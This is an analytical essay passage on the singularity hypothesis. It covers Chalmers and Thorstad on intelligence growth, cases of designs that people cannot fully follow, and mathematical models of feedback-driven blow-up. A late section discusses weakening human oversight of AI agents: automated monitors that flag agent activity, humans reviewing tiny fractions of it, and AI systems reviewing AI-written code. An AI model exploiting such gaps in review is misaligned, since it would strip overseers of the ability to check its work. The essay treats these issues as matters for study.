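The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that a series of ever smaller improvements will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each new machine has to improve on its creator by at least a fixed amount. He is right that the argument is formally valid, but a definition can't guarantee that the next machine will exist. Chalmers accepts that McDermott could still deny the claim that AI systems will always be able to create it, which is the proportionality thesis again.

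Chalmers then tried to show that much of his conclusion would hold even if McDermott were right about the limit. In his view, a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be about as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2010 article, where he stipulated that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. If speed and numbers can produce something "quite close to a singularity," the concept depends less on intelligence than it first appeared to.

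Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and human culture keeps developing, so our descendants would eventually reach the level of AI++ without help from machines. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timetable. At that rate, IQ would rise by only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach the level of AI+ but not AI++.

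This exchange shows that Chalmers's conclusion is weaker than his definition requires. He defines a singularity as a process in which machines design better machines, but he concludes only that AI++ will exist within a few centuries. If human engineers designed an AI++ themselves after two hundred years of work, his conclusion would be true, but there would have been no singularity in his sense. Evidence that superintelligent machines exist would therefore not show that a singularity had happened unless we also knew who designed them and how quickly.

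Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody experiences it. He imagined machines inhabiting a simulated world that runs faster and faster. People outside would soon be unable to follow it, and might not even recognise it as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. If everything inside sped up by the same factor, the inhabitants would notice no change.

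Chalmers doubted that the process would be so well hidden, because the inhabitants would probably have some slower processes to compare themselves with, and better methods of thinking would show up in what they could do. Even if no participant or spectator noticed an explosion, it could still be a fact about how the machines work, just as a traveller can cross an event horizon without noticing. But Hutter's case does show that "rapid" depends on the clock used, since a simulated world that changes enormously in a day of outside time may be developing at an ordinary pace by its own clock.

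### Thorstad's stronger hypothesis

None of the 26 responses focused on the proportionality thesis. This mildly disappointed Chalmers, who thought the success of his argument might depend largely on that thesis. A decade later, the philosopher David Thorstad examined it closely.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that this will result in a "fundamental discontinuity in human history." After that discontinuity, our fate would depend largely on how we interact with artificial agents. He later specifies that these agents would be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and firmly in control of human destiny.

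The discontinuity is a change in who controls the future, not a mathematical one, since the exponential and hyperbolic curves that Thorstad considers have no jumps. This makes the clause intelligible but separate from the claim about growth. Thorstad's hypothesis would be false if people handed control of governments and armies to large numbers of mediocre machines, and also if they built machines a thousand times more intelligent than themselves but kept them under control.

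The version Thorstad criticizes is more demanding than Chalmers's. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, and he suggests that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But twenty years is well within the decades Chalmers allows. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's conclusions about very fast growth and still think Chalmers's slower version fairly likely.

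Thorstad doubts the singularity hypothesis but doesn't argue that the concept is incoherent. He grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a cogent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, and he says his reasons for doubt don't show that the hypothesis is physically impossible.

### Five reasons to doubt the growth

The first reason concerns the burden of proof. Growth of this kind would be so unusual that Thorstad gives it a low initial probability, which he thinks only very strong evidence could raise. This argument presupposes that the hypothesis makes sense, since we can't judge how improbable a claim is without understanding it.

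His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips shows the same pattern. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the amount of research needed to maintain that pace grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machines can't escape the problem by being better researchers, because the difficulty lies in the task. Even a small decline in returns can have a large effect over many generations, as the table above shows.

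Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot go any faster, the whole computation runs only ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which are unlikely to all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. His fourth, closely related reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat. Chalmers had already accepted that physics rules out an infinite explosion, so he and Thorstad disagree only about how soon the limits would matter.

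Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, the linear result depends partly on measuring performance with Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Thorstad replies to such complaints that advocates of the singularity are welcome to propose other measures that show consistent exponential improvement.

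This fifth reason also raises a question about coherence. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad asks advocates to say what "intelligent" means if that is true, and why a machine with even more of this quality would be better at designing machines or have great power over people. The demand is fair, because enormous growth may not matter very much on a scale that makes it easy to show. Chalmers has to meet the same demand, because his argument needs a measure of G on which gains are proportionate and high values lead to something we care about.

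Thorstad also examines the arguments for rapid growth. He objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

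Bostrom's model is more explicit than Chalmers's. The speed at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

rate of change = optimization power / recalcitrance

If the machines do the work of improving AI, effort rises in proportion to their intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and hyperbolic if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. To support the assumption of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubles every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since research on chips had to increase eighteenfold, and that intelligence did not double along with hardware.

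Thorstad's case against Bostrom's hyperbola depends mainly on the second reply, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. Over the same 43 years, a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors about three million times, far more than the eighteenfold rise in effort. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, correcting for the extra effort would lower the power r in the feedback equation from 2 to about 1.8, which still produces an infinity. We can't assess Thorstad's claim about intelligence without a way to measure it.

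### Replies to the growth objections

In 2010, Chalmers had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He thought that a modest rise in intelligence and a large rise in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He also doubted that machines would get stuck at a design that no small change could improve, because designers can foresee a promising but very different design and move straight to it. These points make it harder to be sure that growth would stop early, but they do little to show that it would continue through many generations.

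A later paper, *Rebooting the singularity*, defends both a weak and a strong form of the singularity hypothesis. It cites evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible, and gives a mathematical model of the conditions under which we should expect it. It concludes that both forms still deserve serious attention. This is a claim about their likelihood, and is compatible with the question remaining open.

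Thorstad softened his wording between versions. In the working paper (2022), he called the growth assumptions "implausible," recommended "very low credence" until advocates produce much better evidence, and wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. In the published version, he called the assumptions "undersupported," recommended "low credence," and added that others may disagree about whether this should be uncontroversial.

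Many AI researchers seem to take seriously a much weaker claim than the hypothesis Thorstad disputes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about an argument that AI systems which do nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent, much as in earlier surveys since 2016. Such a speedup doesn't require machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people or a loss of human control, so a researcher could think it fairly likely and still agree with Thorstad.

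## From evolved circuits to machine-written proofs: designs that designers cannot follow

In the comprehension sense, the singularity is the point where human designers can no longer follow how machines arrive at their designs. People who expect this usually think computing power will bring it about. A machine that tries millions of possibilities in an afternoon may find a design that works in a way no engineer could follow. If most new technology came out of such searches, we would use many devices that nobody had designed in the ordinary sense. This claim is easier to test than most claims about the singularity because, since at least 1976, engineers and mathematicians have relied on machine-made results that they could not fully follow.

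### Four abilities that can fail separately

The word "follow" can refer to any of four abilities:

- following the process, which means knowing how a design came about
- understanding the product, which means knowing why it works
- checking the product, which means being able to establish that it works
- foreseeing its effects once people use it

People can lack one of these and still have the others. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could easily check that it relieved pain, but nobody knew how until John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 understood and tested their product but did not foresee that it would damage the ozone layer.

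As usually worded, the comprehension sense requires only that people cannot follow how a result was produced, which is often true of human work. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that a written proof gives logical form to ideas its discoverer reached by a very different path, which nobody can reconstruct. An engineer's colleagues rarely know how she got her idea either, but they can read the drawing, build the device and test it. If not knowing the process were enough for a singularity, many human inventions would already qualify. The comprehension sense describes something new only if people also lose the ability to understand or check the products.

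### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. For example, no human could live long enough to inspect every step of a large computer simulation.

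This definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. A lock's workings may be opaque to its owner but clear to a locksmith, and they may become clear to the owner after she takes a course. Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues, since a person can know more or fewer of the relevant elements. Anyone who wants to date a singularity by opacity therefore has to say to whom the process must be opaque, how opaque it must be, and for how long.

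Essential opacity is already common, so it does not settle the question, even though study cannot remove it. Meteorologists have used computers to forecast the weather since the 1950s, and no meteorologist could work through all the arithmetic behind tomorrow's forecast. They still know the equations, understand why storms form, and find out the next day whether the forecast was right.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person trying to understand them. If he is right, a more intelligent observer might face the same difficulty. A machine that produces a design people can't understand may then not understand it either, so we can't infer a superior mind from such a design.

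### The four-colour proof

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that depended on about 1,200 hours of computing. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that if a map containing it needs five colours, so does some smaller map. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five.

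Mathematicians could understand the strategy behind the proof of the four-colour theorem, but nobody could read through the computer's part. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians meant by "proof." He held that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is correct. On his view, anyone who accepts the theorem relies partly on an experiment, because the evidence includes the output of a computer run.

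Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon, who first earns mathematicians' trust with brilliant proofs they can follow. Later Simon announces results too hard to explain to them, and they begin to write "Simon says" in their papers as a justification. Tymoczko thought the appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although people have better reasons to trust computers because they know how the machines work.

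The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability lets people check a proof but is not part of what makes it a proof, and that mathematicians had simply acquired a new way of checking. Teller's view fits the later history better. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part of the proof that people had worked through by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version, in which a general-purpose proof-checking program confirmed every step. Anyone who trusts that program no longer has to trust code that Appel and Haken wrote for one problem.

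So the proof could still be checked, and the checking even improved. But many mathematicians still want to understand the result, because they know that each arrangement works but don't know any simple reason why four colours are always enough.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a much smaller device that he understood far less well. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used artificial evolution to configure a type of chip whose connections software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

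The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's cells, in a 10 by 10 corner. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, played it the tones and scored its output. He made each new generation from the better strings, with some recombination and random changes. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* reports that by generation 220 the circuit did little more than copy its input, and that it solved the task after just over 4,000 generations. That is about 200,000 tests, which took two to three weeks at a few seconds each.

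An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, a regular pulse for timing the incoming signal. Thompson's circuit had no clock and no external components. Its cells respond within billionths of a second, but it had to distinguish a signal that repeats every millisecond from one that repeats every tenth of a millisecond.

To find out which parts mattered, Thompson fixed cells one at a time at a constant value. He could disable more than half of the 100 cells without making the circuit perform worse. A few of the remaining cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. They must have influenced the other cells in some way the chip's makers had not intended, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later used laboratory tests to trace much of the circuit's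 operation, but they could not fully explain how it measured time.

Thompson wrote the rules of the search, so he knew them completely. But he could have recorded every change in every generation and still learned only which changes scored well, not why. That record would not have been enough for him to understand how the final circuit worked.

Thompson could still check the circuit with two tones and an oscilloscope, but such a check covers only the conditions of the test. The circuit performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over roughly the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Thompson had to try changes to find out which ones would break the circuit, whereas an engineer who understands a circuit can predict them.

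The loss of understanding is less serious in mathematics than in engineering. A correct proof covers every case of the theorem, even if the proof is hard to follow, whereas a test of a device covers only a sample of the situations in which people might use it.

### Radio chips with no familiar parts

In December 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University, with Uday Khankhoje of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reported a method for designing the metal structures that guide and combine signals on wireless chips. Engineers usually build these structures from a few familiar shapes and adjust the dimensions. The team instead divided the available area into small squares, each either metal or empty, and trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of squares would affect radio waves. The network made its predictions almost instantly, much faster than a conventional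 simulation, so a search program could try a very large number of patterns.

The winning patterns look random. Sengupta said that people can't really understand them, although the patterns can work better than conventional designs. The team then manufactured chips and measured their performance. Sengupta warned that the method can produce faulty designs, which human engineers have to correct.

Engineers understand this chip better than Thompson understood his circuit. The laws that govern radio waves in metal are well known, and an ordinary simulation can calculate what any pattern does. Engineers can therefore predict the chip's behaviour in untested conditions, provided they simulate those conditions first. But they lack an explanation of what each part of the pattern is for and what would happen without it.

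### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the reasoning for only ten families, so outside mathematicians could follow little of how the model reached its results.

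By late November, about 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument and confirm that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. A person still has to read the formal statement and check that it matches the manuscript's claim, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

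A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

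This was an ordinary failure, and people caught it quickly. It also shows the risk of going without a formal check, since an error in one manuscript can spread to every other that relies on it. Human checking is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts close to his own field and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

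Some manuscripts were easier to understand than others. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Another mathematician found that the papers he read cited earlier work better than he had expected. Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing, which a better draft would fix. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles.

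Klainerman's deeper complaint would apply even if every proof were correct and clearly written. He thinks the purpose of mathematics is to find ideas that explain many facts at once, and that proofs are only a way to validate them. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's argument, but Galois's ideas changed all of algebra. On this view, a machine could settle hundreds of open questions and leave mathematicians understanding little more than before.

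OpenAI's best-known result can be checked without reading all the work that produced it. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words in which such systems read and write. It estimates that one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. OpenAI's formalisation and verification took 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

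### Code written by the systems it will build

The comprehension sense is about machines that design machines, so the most direct evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure of more than 90 percent, as of November.

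Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as messages between staff, and reported no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

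Anthropic reported these figures about its own product. The share of code measures quantity, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a person may write the few lines that matter most. METR, an independent evaluator, examined AI research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

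None of these numbers measures whether people understand the code. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. It reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If so, programmers who no longer write the code may still be able to read it, though they may not always do so. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's documentation for a model released in February 2026 that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand." One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

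In Humphreys's terms, most of this code is opaque to the people responsible for it, but not essentially opaque, because they could study any given piece if they had the time. In the large software projects that companies ran before AI, no programmer knew all the code either, but somebody knew each part, whereas now there may be parts that no person has ever known.

### Do these cases add up to a rupture?

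If extreme computing power caused the loss of understanding, the loss should be greatest where the computing was greatest. It isn't. Thompson's circuit used fewer than half of 100 cells and came from a search that ran for a few weeks on equipment from the 1990s, and it is harder to explain than most of what came later. Large searches can also give perfectly clear results. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used one of the fastest computers of the time to look for exceptions to a conjecture by Leonhard Euler, and found this one:

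27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check it with a pencil. People also produce opaque results without machines. Klainerman says that the proof he and his colleagues gave of the stability of black holes is spread over many technical papers and runs to well over two thousand pages. He can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why the result is true.

Whether people can understand a result therefore depends more on the kind of result than on how much computing produced it. Results are easier to understand if they have few parts, or parts with separate jobs. Engineers deliberately design this way because they have to maintain what they build. Evolution has no such constraint, and neither does a search program unless somebody rewards it for simplicity.

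The losses also came at different times in different fields, and they were of different kinds.

| Case | Following the process | Understanding the product | Checking it | Foreseeing its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour proof, 1976 | Strategy yes, single steps no | Little insight into why it is true | Yes, by machine | Not an issue |
| Evolved circuit, 1996 | Rules of the search only | Mostly lost | Yes, in tested conditions | Lost outside those conditions |
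| Radio chips, 2024 | Rules of the search only | Laws yes, purpose of each part no | Yes, by measurement | Yes, where engineers can simulate |
| OpenAI manuscripts, 2026 | Very little | Varies | By machine for some, slowly by people for the rest | Unclear |
| Code at Anthropic, 2026 | Possible in principle, rare in practice | Possible in principle | By people and machines together | Unclear |

The table shows no single date after which designers could no longer follow their designs. In every case, the ability to check designs lasted longest, because people would not have adopted a product that they could neither understand nor check. Cases in which checking failed may be missing from the table because they never became famous successes.

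A defender of the comprehension sense could reasonably answer that a break may still happen once enough fields produce designs that people cannot understand. This makes the singularity a threshold, like the one Kurzweil needed for his exponential curve. As with the prediction sense, the defender then has to specify which fields count, and also what share of their designs must be beyond human understanding.

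### When explanation catches up

People can also come to understand work that was opaque at first. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas simplified the four-colour proof to 633 arrangements, about a third as many as Appel and Haken had needed. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that work had led to further developments. This is the company's own claim, but mathematicians can hardly develop an argument further without understanding much of it.

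Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues, who worked with Google DeepMind, tested whether people can learn ideas that a machine found for itself. They used AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to strategic ideas. For each idea, they collected positions in which it decided AlphaZero's move.

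They then discarded most of the candidates, keeping an idea only if training on examples of it helped a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero play better in new positions. They also compared the ideas with human games to remove those that people already used.

Four of the world's strongest grandmasters took part in the last stage. Each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally tried a new set based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each set had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest improvement amounts to about one extra correct answer and the largest to about five.

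The study, first released in 2023, is good evidence that people can learn some of a machine's ideas, even when the machine is much stronger and has never learned from people. It is weaker evidence about how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. The sample was tiny, there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero, and the researchers had chosen ideas that were easy to teach, at least to another program. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than a stated principle, so a player could get better at finding the moves without being able to say why they are good.

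### The strongest case for a real break

The failures of understanding so far have been limited to particular designs and proofs, some of which people later managed to explain. Someone who expects a singularity can accept this and still argue that human explanations will permanently fall behind what machines produce.

One reason is speed. If a hundred specialists did nothing but digest the 719 manuscripts that remained after OpenAI's withdrawals, and each manuscript took one specialist two weeks, they would finish in a little over fourteen weeks. If a batch of the same size arrived every month, they would digest about 220 manuscripts a month and fall behind by about 500. Anyone could choose to study any of the manuscripts, but mathematicians as a group would understand a shrinking fraction of known mathematics. Klainerman observes that AI can already write papers much faster than mathematicians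 can check and understand them.

But people don't have to understand everything. They could choose the hundred most important results each month, or use AI systems to find simpler proofs and write better explanations. A growing backlog is a break only if it includes what people most need to know and the machines that produce the results can't help explain them.

Some results may have no short explanation. Suppose mathematicians could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this, so no such maximum can be calculated. There must therefore be statements short enough to print on one line whose shortest proofs, in a given system of axioms, would fill more books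 than anyone could read. New axioms can drastically shorten some of these proofs, as Kurt Gödel noted in the same year, but never all of them. Nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about have such long proofs, or whether the best designs for chips and AI systems also lack short explanations.

It would be more worrying if machines also took over the checking. This has happened in mathematics without much harm, because Lean relies on a small core program that people wrote, understand and can test. The program always gives the same result for the same proof and has no goals that could bias it. Anthropic now has a version of Claude review every proposed change to its code before engineers merge it. That reviewer is a large neural network, as opaque as the system whose work it reviews, and it may miss the same errors, so trusting it is closer to taking an authority's word than to relying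 on Lean.

Monitoring AI agents already depends heavily on automated reviewers. At Anthropic, automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI. That estimate excludes engineers who review work they asked for, so it understates how much people see. Anthropic expects the pressure on human reviewers to grow, because once people only review code, a reviewer who can't keep up will slow everything else.

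Such a change might be hard to reverse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) warns that as people do less AI research, they may lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. Reviewers learn to judge designs largely by making them. If a generation of engineers never makes designs, machines will have to do more of the reviewing, and the next generation will have even less chance to learn. OpenAI has warned that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand." This loss of expertise could happen even if the machines were comprehensible in principle, though a company's warning is not evidence that it will.

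This gives the comprehension sense its best definition. The singularity would be the period in which people permanently lose the ability to check important designs except by asking other machines that they can't check either. Auditors could gather evidence for or against it, for example by planting faults in machine-made designs and recording over the years how many of them people find without relying on an AI system's word. The loss wouldn't imply that anything had gone wrong, since the machines might be reliable and the designs excellent. People would then be like airline passengers, who have good reason to trust the aircraft and no way to inspect it, except that no human engineers could inspect the designs for them.

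### Whether human understanding has limits

Whether such a loss could be permanent depends partly on an old dispute about the human mind. The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that people are "universal explainers," able to understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. Human thought is a physical process, so a computer could reproduce it. People can follow any program step by step, and can add to their speed and memory with pencils or computers. On this view, a superhuman mind could think faster than we do and hold more in memory, but it could not have an explanation that we could not understand. Vinge's "strong superhumanity," a mind different in kind from ours, would then be impossible.

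The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its usual name, cognitive closure, in 1989. A mind is closed to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Noam Chomsky has observed that rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime number, because they have no concept of a prime. McGinn thinks it would be strange if evolution had given such limits to every species except ours. Deutsch replies that the ability to explain is all or nothing, like a computer's ability to run any program, and that humans have crossed a threshold that rats have not.

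Deutsch's argument has a gap, because a person might carry out a computation without understanding it. With several lifetimes and enough paper, someone could do all the arithmetic AlphaZero uses to choose a move. She would have the right move, but she might know no more about chess than when she started. Deutsch can answer that the arithmetic is not an explanation, and that if there is a true account of why the move is good, people can grasp it. But the universality of computers doesn't establish that people can grasp every such account. It shows that they can reproduce the steps of any mind, and the dispute is over whether that is enough to acquire the concepts.

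The case for fixed limits is not conclusive either. The analogy with rats shows that some minds have limits they can't detect, but people can at least describe many of their own and build instruments to work around them. An unexplained design can't prove that human understanding has fixed limits, because somebody might explain it later. AlphaZero's ideas looked alien to many players at first, but grandmasters learned some of them from a few dozen examples.

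For the singularity, how long an explanation takes may matter more than whether one is possible. If Deutsch is right but it takes three centuries to understand the designs of 2040, nobody alive in 2040 will live to see them explained. Even if McGinn is right that some subjects are closed to us, they may have nothing to do with engineering. His own example was the relation between consciousness and the brain, and people have always managed without an explanation of that.

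## The mathematics since 2025: when a feedback loop could reach infinity

Since 2025, as AI companies have begun to automate their own research, economists and philosophers have returned to the growth sense of the singularity. Most of them focus on software and ask whether AI systems that write better AI programs could keep speeding up progress even if the stock of computer chips stayed fixed.

Models of the feedback loop usually start from the rule that the speed of progress is proportional to a power of current capability. If the power is above 1, capability reaches infinity on a finite date, and if it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Ord shows in his August 2026 paper that this division depends on using a power law. Under other rules, growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

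### The blow-up condition

Suppose that capability A grows at a speed f(A), which can be any positive function of A. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a kilometre takes a fiftieth of an hour at 50 kilometres an hour. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these steps:

t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A passes every finite level before time t\*. Otherwise, A is finite at every date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

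The table shows how long each doubling takes under two rules that look very similar, starting from A = 2 and using natural logarithms.

| Doubling | f(A) = A log A | f(A) = A (log A)² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All doublings together | No limit | 1.44 |

Under both rules, each doubling takes less time than the last. But under A log A, the law Kurzweil preferred, the doubling times shrink so slowly that their total has no limit. Capability grows double-exponentially, reaching 2^1,000 after 6.9 units of time and 2^1,000,000 after 13.8.

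Ord suggests that A log A might arise because AI researchers learn a little from one another's work. If there are A researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. But even slight duplication of effort would make growth slower than this rule gives, so Ord regards the gap between exponential growth and infinity as narrow in smooth models like this one.

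A curve can also stay small until just before it reaches infinity. If A starts at 0 and grows at the rate f(A) = e^A, it reaches infinity at time 1, but it is only 4.6 at time 0.99 and 13.8 at time 0.999999.

### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

All these equations assume that every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to train a model, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations and epidemics. He then replaces the smooth equation with a series of rounds, in which round n lasts for a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to capability. Capability reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

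- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... add up to infinity.

Finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity, so capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement happen before then. If they do, and the gains have no finite total, capability exceeds every finite level by that date.

Suppose each round doubles capability and the first four rounds last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. The table shows when each round ends if the halving continues, and when it ends if no round can be shorter than 3 months.

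| Round | Capability at the end | Halving continues (month) | Floor of 3 months (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 63 |

If the halving continues, capability reaches infinity at month 48, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. With the floor, capability is 32 times its starting level at month 48 and then grows exponentially, doubling every 3 months. The two cases are identical for the first 45 months.

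Larger gains per round can't take capability to infinity in finite time if the rounds stay too long. Suppose every round takes 3 months and squares capability, starting from 2. Capability is 65,536 after one year and about 10^77 after two. During the eighth round it doubles every 17 hours on average, but it remains finite at every later date. So a doubling time that shrinks towards zero is not enough for a singularity.

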